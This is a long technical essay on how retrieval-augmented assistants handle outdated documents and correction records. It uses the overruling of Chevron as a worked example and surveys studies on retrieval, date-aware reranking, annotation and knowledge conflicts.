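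Keyword search scored nearly perfectly on LIMIT. But when the researchers replaced words in the small version's documents with synonyms ("spectacles" for "glasses"), its score dropped by nearly 90%, below the scores of most embedding models. The direct question about *Chevron* contains a rare name that suits keyword search, whereas the paraphrased one avoids the name and needs embeddings. Either search can therefore fail on questions about *Chevron*, and merging the results of both covers more questions than using one alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that was given all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions at once, made no mistakes, so the task is easy for a strong reranker.

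### HoH: old and new versions in one collection

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *HoH*, the most direct test of how old documents compete with new ones. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and found 3.7 million pairs of sentences that had changed. Simple rules removed about three-quarters of the pairs, such as those with only spelling corrections. A small language model, trained on 2,000 pairs that people had labeled, then removed most of the rest, which it classified as non-factual changes. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a question with an old and a new answer for each remaining pair. For example, one question asks who is Master of the Horse, an office that had passed from Lord de Mauley to Lord Ashton of Hyde.

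The result was 96,124 questions and a search engine with 219,463 documents, including current and past versions of the articles. The researchers tested 10,000 of the questions. Ordinary keyword search was about as likely to return an outdated answer as a current one. Its top five results included a document with the current answer for 87.1% of these questions and one with the outdated answer for 88.4%.

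Ouyang and colleagues then lowered the scores of older documents. This reduced the share of questions with an outdated answer in the top five to 49.5%, but it also reduced the share with a current answer, to 70.2%. The standard setup then split the top 20 documents from this search into passages, and an embedding model picked five. The current answer was in the 20 documents for 78.4% of questions and in the five passages for 73.1%. For the outdated answer, the figures were 59.0% and 55.1%. The embedding model kept about 93% of each, so this step again removed outdated answers at about the same rate as current ones.

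About 96% of HoH's questions have only one outdated answer, so the current document rarely competes with many outdated ones. This makes HoH an easy test compared with the *Chevron* record, which could compete with thousands. But HoH is hard in another respect, because the old and new versions of a Wikipedia article are nearly identical. Ouyang and colleagues note that outdated documents elsewhere are much more varied.

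To measure how outdated passages affect answers, the researchers chose the passages themselves. They gave the models the current date and the date of each document, and told them to use the most recent information. With the current passage and two irrelevant ones, Llama 3.1 70B answered 93.0% of questions correctly and 4.3% incorrectly, and answered that it was unsure on the rest. When an outdated passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones, correct answers fell to 81.1% and incorrect answers rose to 14.1%.

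The model did far worse when the current passage was missing. Given one outdated and one irrelevant passage, it answered 11.9% of questions correctly and 83.1% incorrectly. With no passages, it was wrong only 28.6% of the time, because it usually said it was unsure. A search that returns outdated documents without the correction can therefore lead to more wrong answers than no search.

These results give a rough estimate for the *Chevron* assistant. If the record reaches the top five for 12.2% of questions, and accuracy is 81% with it and 12% without it, the total is

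0.122 × 0.81 + 0.878 × 0.12 ≈ 0.20

or about 20%. Even this may be too high, since the 81% comes from contexts with one outdated passage and not four.

The order of the passages also mattered. The table below shows results when the context contained only the current passage and the outdated one. Each cell gives the share of correct answers, then the share of incorrect ones.

| Model | Most relevant first | Newest first | Oldest first |
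|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83% / 10% | 90% / 6% | 75% / 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% / 17% | 71% / 16% | 64% / 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56% / 22% | 42% / 34% | 70% / 9% |
| GPT-4o (1,000 questions) | 78% / 13% | 75% / 17% | 81% / 10% |

Sorting passages by date helped the two Llama models when the newest passage came first, but the other two models did better when it came last. Adding five irrelevant passages changed the pattern again. GPT-4o then scored between 78% and 80% in every order, and Llama 3.1 8B did best with the most relevant passage first. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less sensitive to order. An operator would have to test the order on the model in use.

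### Rerankers and outdated passages

A reranker could in principle notice that a passage is out of date. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 rerankers on 7,316 questions about facts that had changed, such as who coaches a football club. For each question, the reranker had to order 51 passages, each with a date, and only one gave the current answer. The others were older passages or parts of the current article that didn't answer the question.

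Ranking the 51 passages at random would have put the right one in the top five about 10% of the time. On questions that explicitly asked for the latest fact, the right passage reached the top five 41% of the time with MonoT5, an older reranker, 88% with Qwen3-Reranker-8B, and 99% with GPT-4o used as a reranker. But GPT-4o's average score for the position of the right passage was about the same as if it had always ranked that passage second.

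When rerankers placed a wrong passage above the right one, the wrong passage was outdated in 84% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. This share depends partly on how many of the 50 wrong passages were outdated to begin with, so it doesn't prove that rerankers prefer old text. A strong reranker may still be enough to get a record into the top five, though probably with an outdated document above it.

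Some systems also grade the retrieved documents and discard bad ones. A well-known design, Corrective RAG, searches the web when its grader rejects everything. Despite the name, it corrects poor retrieval, not false facts. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026) examined which words influenced the grader in only nine examples, and found that it relied mainly on whether the same names appeared in the question and the document. If the finding holds more widely, such a grader would approve old opinions about *Chevron* because they contain the right name.

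### Retraction notices as correction records

When a scientific journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice, and public databases such as Retraction Watch collect these notices. The paper itself often stays online, so an assistant can retrieve it without the notice.

Language models often fail to recognize retracted papers from their weights alone. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models without web search the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted before October 2023, and asked whether each had been retracted. The models answered no for between 82% and 88% of the papers, although all three had training data from well after the retractions. The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* describes a related test in which ChatGPT judged claims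 from retracted papers. It called almost two-thirds of them true, partly true or consistent with research, and only 1% false.

Assistants with access to current sources do better, but not reliably. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted papers. For each paper, they asked every tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles, a summary of the paper, whether it was retracted and why. When asked for the overview and relevant articles, Microsoft Copilot presented two of the 15 papers without a warning, and SciSpace, a tool made for researchers, presented eight. ChatGPT 5 did best overall, getting all five answers right for eight papers. The three research tools did not get all five right for any paper. In a similar test by *MIT Technology Review*, which beSpacific republished,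 Elicit cited five of 21 retracted papers, Perplexity 11 and Ai2 ScholarQA 17.

These studies don't separate failures of search from failures of the language model, but the k/(n + 1) model doesn't explain why search would return a single paper instead of a notice. A more likely explanation is that the notice is less relevant to the question. A search for whether a diet prevents heart disease will return a paper about diets and hearts, while the notice may discuss only errors in the data. A correction that describes what went wrong, instead of restating the subject and the right answer, will have the same problem.

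In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, the librarian Aaron Tay found some evidence that putting the word "RETRACTED" in a paper's title helps a model identify the retraction. The research tool Undermind reported the retraction of an obscure paper because the title in its database included that word. It had missed a much more famous retraction when the title lacked it. Two other tools, scite and Primo, labeled a paper as retracted in their search results and then summarized it without a warning, so a label for human readers doesn't necessarily reach the model. Thelwall's data included three papers with "RETRACTED:" at the start of the title, and the models identified the retraction in eight of nine attempts when given the full text.

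### A separate index for corrections

The simplest way to avoid this competition is to store corrections in their own index, search it first, and reserve a place in the context for the best match. A correction then competes only with other corrections, however many outdated documents the main collection contains.

*What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) reports that a keyword search over a collection of updates, expanded with terms from its first results, ranked the right update first at every collection size tested. The remaining errors arose after retrieval, mostly on questions that combined two facts.

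The operator still needs a threshold or reranker to leave the reserved place empty when no correction applies. The separate index thus makes the second premise easier to satisfy but the first more important. The stale documents also remain in the main collection, and some will still appear in the context beside the correction record.

### Boosting and date-aware ranking

Boosting keeps a single index but raises the scores of some documents. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a score for its source's reliability. The paper describes this method as intentionally simple, and it is easy to add to an existing system. For *Chevron*, though, boosting reliable sources is the wrong approach, because some of the most misleading documents are genuine Supreme Court opinions.

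An operator could instead boost only the correction records, but the boost would apply to every question. In the earlier table of invented similarities, the *Chevron* record scored 0.62 for the paraphrased question and 0.74 for the one about 2010. Suppose the fifth-best stale passage scores 0.78 for both. To get the record into the top five for the paraphrased question, the operator must multiply its score by at least 1.26, which also raises its score for the 2010 question to 0.93. The boost therefore puts the record in the context for the 2010 question, where it doesn't belong and wouldn't otherwise have appeared.

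Ranking by date has a similar drawback. An and colleagues measured it on two sets of questions, one about facts that had changed and one for which the age of a document didn't matter. The scores below are out of 100, and a higher score means the right passages were nearer the top.

| Reranking method | Changed facts | Age irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B alone | 62.4 | 60.9 |
| TempRALM, which adds a score for recency | 77.8 | 40.3 |
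| MRAG, a time-aware method with several stages | 78.4 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B with an optimized instruction | 77.7 | 61.0 |

TempRALM improved results on changed facts but made them much worse on other questions. The optimized instruction improved results on changed facts almost as much without making the others worse, which suggests that a language model can judge when dates matter if the instruction is well worded. But these results may not carry over to other collections. MRAG lost little in this test, but in Ouyang and colleagues' tests it reduced the share of questions with a current passage in the top five from 73% to 32%.

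The date on a document can also mislead. If documents are ranked by date, a textbook reprinted in 2026 that still teaches *Chevron* would outrank a correction dated June 2024. *When Old Facts Return* (2026), which compared several memory systems, warns that sorting everything by date can sacrifice relevance, and that a model told to favor recent statements can still choose the wrong one.

Another option is to train the retriever on whether corrections succeed. In *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization*, Nafee, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a retriever to choose the examples that accompany a correction, rewarding it whenever the model gave the new answer. On 100 test cases with Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate was 89%, compared with 76% when an earlier method chose examples by similarity. However, only 66% of unrelated answers stayed correct, compared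 with 76% under the earlier method. The reward depended only on whether the correction worked, so training did not directly discourage changes to unrelated answers.

### Deleting or annotating stale documents

Deleting the stale documents works reliably only if nearly all of them are deleted. In the k/(n + 1) model with 40 stale documents and a top-5, deleting half of them raises the record's chance of retrieval from 12% to only 24%. Deleting 36 raises it to 100%, because the remaining four and the record all fit in the top five. Since the stale documents use many different wordings, finding the last few may take more work than finding the first thirty. An operator also can't delete stale pages that an assistant finds on the open web.

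Deleting retracted papers is often reasonable. Scopus AI seems to exclude them from its results, and Tay recommends this as the default for research tools. Labenbacher and colleagues agree for tools that review evidence, but note that a general assistant may need retracted papers to answer questions about the history of science. The reasons to keep old documents are even stronger in legal collections. A 2005 opinion that applied *Chevron* may contain other rulings that are still good law, and the assistant needs such opinions to describe the law as it stood in 2010.

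*When Old Facts Return* examines a milder form of deletion, in which the software keeps a superseded statement but marks it as retired, so searches for current facts don't return it. This suits a store of short statements with one fact each, but is harder to apply to a forty-page opinion in which only one paragraph is out of date.

Annotation leaves the document in place and adds the correction to it. For *Chevron*, staff or software could put a line above each affected passage: "The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* on 28 June 2024; earlier decisions that relied on it generally stand." A stale passage that outranks the record then brings the correction into the context, even when there are many stale documents. The line has to be in the text the model reads, since scite and Primo show that a label elsewhere may have no effect. It also has to be on every affected passage, because the software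 may retrieve the middle of an opinion without its first page.

Assistants can miss even a prominent retraction label. Tay uploaded a PDF with "RETRACTED" printed across the whole page to several assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini, and they summarized it without a warning. The software that extracts text from PDFs may have dropped the stamp, or the stamp may have reached the models without affecting their summaries. Adding the warning as plain text avoids the first problem but not the second. Tay suggests having ordinary code, not the language model, mark any retracted paper in the finished answer.

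Most of the work in annotation is finding the passages. The record's "wrong claim" field can serve as a search query, and a language model can check each result. But someone has to repeat the search whenever new documents arrive and update every note if the correction changes. An operator with a large legal collection may find it more practical to start with a separate index, which works as soon as the record exists, and then annotate the stale passages that users' questions retrieve most often.

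## When the correction and the old claim are both in front of the model

Reserving a place in the context gets the *Chevron* record to the model, but old opinions will often be there too. The third premise is that the model's answer still follows the record. Most of the evidence comes from two 2026 studies. One placed a correction beside an outdated text, and the other gave models an outdated statement without a correction.

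### One correcting sentence beside an outdated text

In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, Asa Shepard tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024. The model read a text of 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) about invented people, projects and places, so it could not know the answers from training. One fact in the text was out of date. Shepard also gave the model between 1 and 512 single-sentence updates. Exactly one corrected the outdated fact, and any others revised different facts of the same kind.

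The main questions were multiple-choice and two-hop. For example, a question might ask what year a project's leader was hired, when one paragraph names the leader and another gives the year. If the year has changed, the model has to take the name from the old text but ignore the year given there.

Shepard kept only questions that the model answered wrongly from the outdated text and correctly from a corrected version. A model that ignored every update would therefore score 0%, and one that always used the right update could score 100%. The table shows results for 255 two-hop questions.

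| Updates placed beside the outdated text | 1 update in the store | 512 updates in the store |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 34.1% | 9.0% |
| All of them, newest first | 34.1% | 7.8% |
| All of them, most relevant first | 34.1% | 19.6% |
| Only the newest for each fact | 34.1% | 22.0% |
| Only those that a search ranked highest | 34.1% | 23.5% |

Even when the context held only one update, the correction fixed only about a third of the errors. When the context held all 512 updates, the model chose the outdated answer 64% of the time and a different wrong answer 26% of the time. Searching for the right update helped, but the model still failed to use it on most questions. Shepard also tried writing the updates into the model's saved internal state for the text. This worked about as well as putting them in the context when there was one update, and worse when there were 512.

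The length of the context could have caused the decline, so Shepard replaced the unrelated updates with sentences of the same token length that revised nothing. Performance then fell much less. Most of the harm therefore came from the unrelated updates, which suggests that an operator should include few corrections in the context at a time.

The result was different for questions about a single fact. The model used the correction on about 63% of 448 such questions with one update, and on about 80% with 32 updates in the best order. Adding more updates made no measurable difference. Shepard didn't run the length control on these questions, so it isn't clear why unrelated updates helped. The 63% is close to what Ouyang and colleagues found in HoH, where the same model answered 64–71% of questions correctly when given both a current and an outdated passage.

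### Why the old claim can win

A model may fail to use a correction even though it has processed it. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied dialogues in which a user changes a preference, such as a diet, and later asks the model for the current one. Qwen2.5-7B often gave an old preference. In those cases, a simple classifier trained to read the model's internal state assigned the current preference an average probability of 85%, so the information was still there.

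Guo and colleagues attribute this partly to *attention*, the calculation that determines how much each earlier part of the context influences the next word. In their simplified model, every statement of the fact gets a score, and the chance of copying a statement depends on its share of the total. For one current statement with score s and k old ones with scores s₁ to sₖ,

P(current) = e^s / (e^s + e^s₁ + … + e^sₖ)

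If all the scores are equal, the correction's chance is 1/(k + 1), or 20% beside four stale passages. If e^s is ten times as large as each of the other terms, the chance rises to 10/14, or 71%. Real models have many layers and can reason before answering, so these numbers are not predictions. But the formula shows how several old statements can together outweigh a correction that scores higher than each of them, much as stale documents can push a record out of the top-k.

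The researchers also tried repeating the current preference in a message just before the question. Accuracy rose from 16% to 99% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 5% to 98% for Mistral-7B, but only from 42% to 65% for Llama-3.1-8B. An operator could do something similar by placing the correction record after the other documents.

### Repeating the question in the correction

In Shepard's experiment, the wording of an update mattered much more than how it reached the model. Shepard tested one update at a time and expressed the same correction in five forms. The results below are for two-hop questions.

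| Form of the update | Share of errors fixed |
|---|---|
| A prose sentence that includes the question and the new answer | 92.9% |
| A template with the question under "Query on file" and the answer under "Verified current finding" | 92.4% |
| The new fact alone | 44.4% |
| The new fact in ordinary record-keeping prose | about 34% |
| A labeled new value, with no mention of the question | 10.6% |

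A label such as "current value" is almost useless if the model can't tell what the value refers to. Including the question in the update solves this problem, but it also pairs the whole two-hop question with its answer, so the model no longer has to combine two facts. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. The improvement might be smaller for single-fact questions, which the model already answered correctly more often.

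The result held on a new set of questions. Shepard also ran a smaller check on Qwen3-8B, where ordinary prose fixed 58% of errors and the template fixed 94%. In another test, on medical records of fictional patients, adding updates in the template raised accuracy on outdated facts from 10.5% to 65.5%.

In a control experiment, Shepard put a false but plausible answer into the template, and the model gave that answer on 87.7% of questions, compared with 0.9% when there was no update. The model could not recognize the error because the right answer appeared nowhere in its context. But the result shows that this wording is as effective for a mistaken correction as for an accurate one, so it is important to control who can write records.

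These differences would matter a lot for the *Chevron* assistant. The earlier calculation combined 80% retrieval with 97% uptake, a figure from tests in which no other document contradicted the correction. With uptake at 34%, the share of right answers would be

0.80 × 0.34 + 0.20 × 0.10 ≈ 0.29

At 93% uptake it would be 76%. Shepard's questions were ones the model had got wrong because of the outdated text, so 29% is probably too pessimistic for an average question. The calculation still shows that a record can reach the model reliably yet fix few errors.

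Another reason for caution is that nearly all the evidence comes from one small model. Except for the medical records, the texts were also synthetic, and Shepard tested the wording with only one update in the context. The successful updates repeated each test question, but an operator has to write a record before knowing how users will phrase their questions.

### One outdated statement and no correction

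Ahmed and colleagues studied how easily an outdated document can displace a right answer. Of their 317 reversals, 87 were in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. They cite *Loper Bright* as one of the changes that motivated the work. They tested 12 models without documents, then a smaller group with documents in the context.

For each model, they first found the questions it answered correctly on its own. They then added a short statement of the old recommendation, with its year, and measured the *poisoning rate*:

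poisoning rate = right answers that became wrong / answers that were right without the document

In this experiment, the outdated statement was alone in the context. The experiment therefore measures the harm a stale document does when the correction is missing, but not whether the model would follow the correction if both were present.

On the medical questions, the researchers varied whether the heading was neutral or labeled the document "most current", and whether the prompt included the instruction "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation."

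| Heading and instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral heading, no instruction | 37% | 30% |
| "Most current", no instruction | 61% | 34% |
| Neutral heading, told to follow the document | 75% | 66% |
| "Most current", told to follow the document | 76% | 66% |

The rows with an instruction to follow the document partly measure how well the model follows instructions. They are still relevant because operators may use such an instruction to make corrections effective. An instruction that applies to every retrieved document also makes the model more likely to follow outdated ones.

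With the instruction and the "most current" heading, poisoning rates for four open models ranged from 66% to 91% in medicine, 20% to 62% in law, 41% to 54% in platform policy and 17% to 35% in software. Larger models weren't consistently safer. Llama-3.1-70B had a higher rate than the 8B version in medicine and law but a lower one in software. With a neutral heading and no instruction, the rate on legal questions was 44% for Qwen2.5-7B and 17% for Llama-3.1-8B, so the *Chevron* assistant's risk could depend greatly on which model it uses.

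GPT-5.5 answered most questions correctly on its own, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. In law it overturned 12 of 46, in software 2 of 18 and in platform policy 2 of 15, though these samples are small. The paper doesn't make clear whether this test included the instruction to follow the document, so the medical figure may overstate the risk under a neutral prompt.

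Asking a model to identify outdated documents doesn't solve the problem either. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B correctly labeled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but it gave the same label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen2.5-7B labeled 76 of the outdated ones uncertain and only one superseded. Both models often followed documents they had flagged when the prompt told them to. Llama gave wrong answers to 35 of the 53 questions it had previously answered correctly, and Qwen to 36 of 49.

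### Publication dates and end dates

A document's date shows how old it is but not whether its claim still holds. A 1995 opinion on an unrelated rule may still be good law. Ahmed and colleagues tested this distinction on 50 reversals where official sources showed when the old recommendation stopped applying.

Each model saw the same prompt with outdated evidence twice, and only the date on which it was supposed to answer differed. One date was before the fact changed and the other was after. The model chose between the old and the new answer. Some versions of the prompt also stated when the evidence stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table. The figures below show how many percentage points the share of old answers fell from the earlier date to the later one. A perfect score is 100.

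| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

With dates alone, a model can succeed only if it has already learned when the rule changed, so the poor results in the first column are partly due to missing information. When the prompt supplied the end date, both large models used it almost perfectly, but the small ones still did poorly.

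The test made this easier than a real conversation would because there were only two possible answers, so the model could reach the new one by ruling out the old one. An assistant answering freely also needs to know what the new rule is, which a correction record can provide.

The researchers also tested how the large models used the evaluation date by copying the internal activations at that date from one prompt into the other. This shifted the answer about as much as changing the date itself. Copying the activations at the document's own date had almost no effect. Some of the components involved also helped the models compare ordinary dates and numbers, so the models may handle an end date with a simple comparison. That would explain why stating the end date explicitly works so well.

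### Date-aware reranking

Another option is to keep stale documents out of the context. Ahmed and colleagues tested a reranker that takes the four documents closest to the question and scores each one:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × supersession

Recency is the document's year, rescaled so that the oldest document in the index gets 0 and the newest gets 1. Supersession is 1 if the document contains explicit language about replacing earlier guidance, and 0 otherwise. The index held one current and two outdated documents for each question.

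| Poisoning rate with correct dates | Ordinary search | Date-aware reranking |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% | 54.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% | 56.3% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% |

The reranker reduced the poisoning rate by between 4.6 and 10 points, but the rate remained above 50% in every case. Without dates, its effect ranged from a 4-point improvement to a 1-point worsening. With incorrect dates, the reranker never selected the current document.

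A recent reprint can also make this formula fail, even when every date is correct. In the paraphrased *Chevron* question, the record's invented similarity was 0.62. Suppose the oldest document in the index is from 2005, and a 2023 memo that states the old rule has a similarity of 0.78. The record, from 2024, scores 0.31 + 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.91, and the memo scores 0.86. If the index also contains a textbook reprinted in 2026 that still presents *Chevron* as current law, with the same similarity of 0.78, the textbook scores 0.89 and the record's score drops to 0.86. Software could avoid this error by using the date the old rule ended instead of the textbook's publication date.

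### Evidence from newer models

Newer models appear much better at choosing between old and current statements when each update is explicit. Guo and colleagues gave several models 36 records in which one value had changed repeatedly, so the context contained 256 old values and one current one. Qwen2.5-7B never gave the current value, and GPT-4o gave it at most four times. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it all 36 times, and DeepSeek V4 Pro gave it 34 times. Shepard's result for 512 updates therefore probably doesn't apply to strong current models, though Shepard's questions required combining facts and Guo's did not.

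More complicated histories still caused errors. Guo and colleagues wrote warehouse and software-release logs in which 2,048 operations moved items between 16 slots, then asked what a slot contained at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8 got 18 right. Both got all 40 right when given the final state instead. This suggests it is better to give the model a record that states the current rule than a list of amendments from which it must work out the result.

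*ContextNest* (2026) reports a small test closer to ordinary document search. Its developers added archived policies that contradicted the current ones, then asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to answer 30 questions about the facts that had changed. The model answered 93% correctly when the search covered both versions and 90% when it covered only the current ones, so the archive caused no measurable loss. In one error, the search returned the archived version without the current one, and the model confidently gave the old answer. The evidence is weak because the test had only 30 questions and was designed by the product's developers, but it suggests that a capable model may handle a simple conflict well when it receives both documents.

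An assistant can also seem to ignore a correction that it never received. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) examined what search assistants did after a web page changed. OpenAI's assistant quoted the old page in answer to about 60% of follow-up questions, even though its service had fetched the new page while handling the same question. Anthropic's assistant never did this. The paper suggests that OpenAI's tool may read a stored copy before the new fetch refreshes it. An operator should inspect the exact text the model received before rewriting a record that seems to have no effect.

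### Rewriting the *Chevron* record

The earlier version of the record stored the right fact, its dates and the conditions for using it. These studies suggest adding the questions that the record answers and stating plainly when the old rule ended. The text shown to the model could be:

| Part | Text the model reads |
|---|---|
| Old rule and its end | From 1984 until 28 June 2024, federal courts had to accept an agency's permissible reading of an ambiguous statute. This rule no longer applies to new decisions. |
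| What stays the same | The old rule is still the right answer to questions about how courts decided cases in that period. Decisions that upheld an agency's action under it generally stand. |
| Questions | Do federal courts still defer to agencies under *Chevron*? Must a court accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute? |
| Current answer | No. The court decides for itself what the statute means. It may consider the agency's view, and it must respect any authority that Congress lawfully gave the agency. |
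| Source | *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, US Supreme Court, 28 June 2024 |

Restating the old rule carries some risk. In *When Old Facts Return*, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 95% of questions correctly when the context gave only the current value, but 85% when the context also gave the old one, in the form "was A; is now B". However, leaving the old rule out of the *Chevron* record would remove information the model needs for the question about 2010, and stale opinions may put the rule in the context anyway.

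Marking the old claim as obsolete also seems to help. In some of Guo and colleagues' dialogues, the user mentioned an old preference again shortly before the question. Qwen2.5-7B then gave the current preference only 12% of the time. When the mention included the words "no longer current", accuracy rose to 63%, about the same as when the mention was removed. For GPT-4o, adding those words raised accuracy from 80% to 98%. This supports annotating stale passages as well as writing an end date in the record.

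The order of the parts of a record may matter for small models. When Guo and colleagues moved a clearly marked old preference closer to the question, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of outdated answers rose from 15% to 37%. GPT-4o gave no outdated answers in either case. The record therefore puts the old rule first and the current answer near the end, close to the user's question. The software can still search on a separate field that begins with the corrected fact.

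The line about what stays the same should protect answers outside the record's scope. In *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained software to choose examples to accompany a new fact. Some examples repeated the fact, some reworded the question, and some stated related facts that had not changed. Unlike Nafee and colleagues, they also penalized changes to related facts, which raised the share that Llama-3.2-3B still got right from 41% to 63%. The edits' success rate also rose, from 87% to 91%. These results support stating what hasn't changed, but they don't show that this works alongside stale opinions, because no document in the tests contradicted the correction.

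A general instruction from the operator to "follow the retrieved documents" would apply equally to the correction record and to a 1995 opinion. The operator could instead tell the model to follow a correction record when it conflicts with another document, but only within the period and conditions that the record gives.

Having software copy each user's question into Shepard's template would guarantee an exact match, but the template also needs an answer to that question, and the record contains only the general rule. If the software retrieved the record by mistake for the question about 2010 and filled in "No", the wording could make the model more likely to give the wrong answer. A short list of questions written by staff is less likely to match a user's exact words, but staff can check it in advance.

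### Untested combinations

None of these studies tested a record that includes both the question and an explicit end date against several genuine documents that contradict it. Shepard tested the wording, mostly on a single model, but not end dates. Ahmed and colleagues tested end dates, but without a competing correction. We also don't know how closely a listed question must match the user's. The record's second question is close to the one about the wildlife agency, but neither listed question resembles a request to outline a brief defending a regulation.

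An operator can test much of this. For each of the five *Chevron* questions, staff could put the record in the context with zero, one and four stale passages, using several phrasings and the model they plan to deploy. Comparing the old record with the new one would show whether the changes help. Staff should look closely at the answers about 2010 and the 2005 decision, because wording that makes the model follow a correction more often could also make it apply the new rule where the old one is still the right answer.

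## When the correction contradicts what the model learned in training

Even if the operator has removed every stale opinion and the *Chevron* record is the only document in the context, the model can still repeat the old claim from its weights, since its training text probably described *Chevron* as current law many times. The fourth premise is that the answer follows the record anyway. Ahmed and colleagues measured 97–100% uptake, which supports this premise. Other studies have found much lower figures, and the reasons affect how an operator should write and deliver a correction.

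### Two early studies with opposite results

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by swapping names in passages. In one passage, they replaced Germany with Taiwan as the country on which the United States declared war in 1917, then asked a model whom the US had fought in World War I. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage.

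The main model tested was T5, an early language model fine-tuned to answer questions from a passage. A version trained on Natural Questions, a standard question set, rarely gave the new answer more than half the time. It kept the original answer for up to 20% of questions, and a version trained on news questions did so for up to 75%. The remaining answers were neither the new one nor the original, and were usually wrong. Larger models kept the original answer more often.

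In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found nearly the opposite in eight later models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. They first asked each model a question without documents. ChatGPT then wrote a new passage supporting a different answer. When the context contained two such passages and nothing else, the models kept their original answers only 2–16% of the time on questions about people, places and works.

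Differences between the passages explain much of the gap, because when Xie and colleagues also tried swapping names, the same models went back to the answers they had learned in training. One altered passage read "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", and ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C. The swap changed the capital's name, but the rest of the sentence still described Washington.

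Training also explains some of the cases in which a model ignores a correction. Longpre and colleagues' model chose the original answer over the new one 27% of the time on new questions whose answers had appeared in its fine-tuning data, but only 1.5% of the time when the answers had not. Adding altered passages to the training data reduced the 27% to 2%. Even so, *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that 2–15% of answers still came from memory after the researchers altered every passage.

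An operator could accidentally recreate the name-swapping test by editing old documents. If staff change "must defer" to "need not defer" in a memo that goes on to explain why deference makes sense, the rest of the memo still supports the old rule. Writing the correction from scratch avoids this problem.

### Before and after the model has answered

The timing of a correction matters too. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about who directed or wrote a work. Each model saw one sentence stating a wrong answer. In one condition, the sentence came just before the question. In another, the model answered first, and the user then wrote that a new source disagreed, gave the sentence and asked again.

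The table shows how often the models adopted the answer in the sentence. The last two columns split the results for the second condition by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page.

| Model | Sentence first | After the model's own answer | Least-viewed third | Most-viewed third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
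| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% |

When the correcting sentence came before their answer, Claude and GPT-5.5 followed it almost every time, even for the best-known subjects. They followed it much less often when it came after their answer, especially for well-known subjects. DeepSeek's figures are low partly because about a quarter of its answers took neither side.

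Some of Llama's resistance was reasonable. One sentence it rejected named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of US senator Rand Paul.

The comparison has a flaw, because the phrase "New source disagrees" appeared only in the second condition and may have made the models less likely to follow the sentence. In a third condition, the user mentioned the model's earlier answer in the same message as the sentence, without that phrase. Claude then followed the sentence 94% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. The larger drop in the second condition could come from the answer appearing in the model's own turn, from the phrase, or from both.

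The models also answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document, so many of the answers they abandoned were already wrong. *Chevron* is probably more like the well-known subjects, because courts and textbooks discuss it so often.

### Corrections that arrive mid-conversation

A record can easily arrive late. A user might ask the paraphrased question about the 1984 Clean Air Act case. The software fails to match it to the record, and the assistant answers that the two-step test is still good law. The user's next message mentions *Chevron* by name, so the software finds the record, and the assistant now has to contradict its earlier answer to follow it.

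If uptake fell to 71%, as it did for GPT-5.5 on well-known subjects, the error would remain in 29% of conversations where the correction is retrieved. In the earlier calculation with 80% retrieval, lowering uptake from 97% to 71% reduces the share of correct answers from about 80% to 59%.

The same problem could affect systems that compare a draft answer with past mistakes, since they find the record only after the model has written the draft. The software can avoid this by discarding the draft and asking the question again with the record included.

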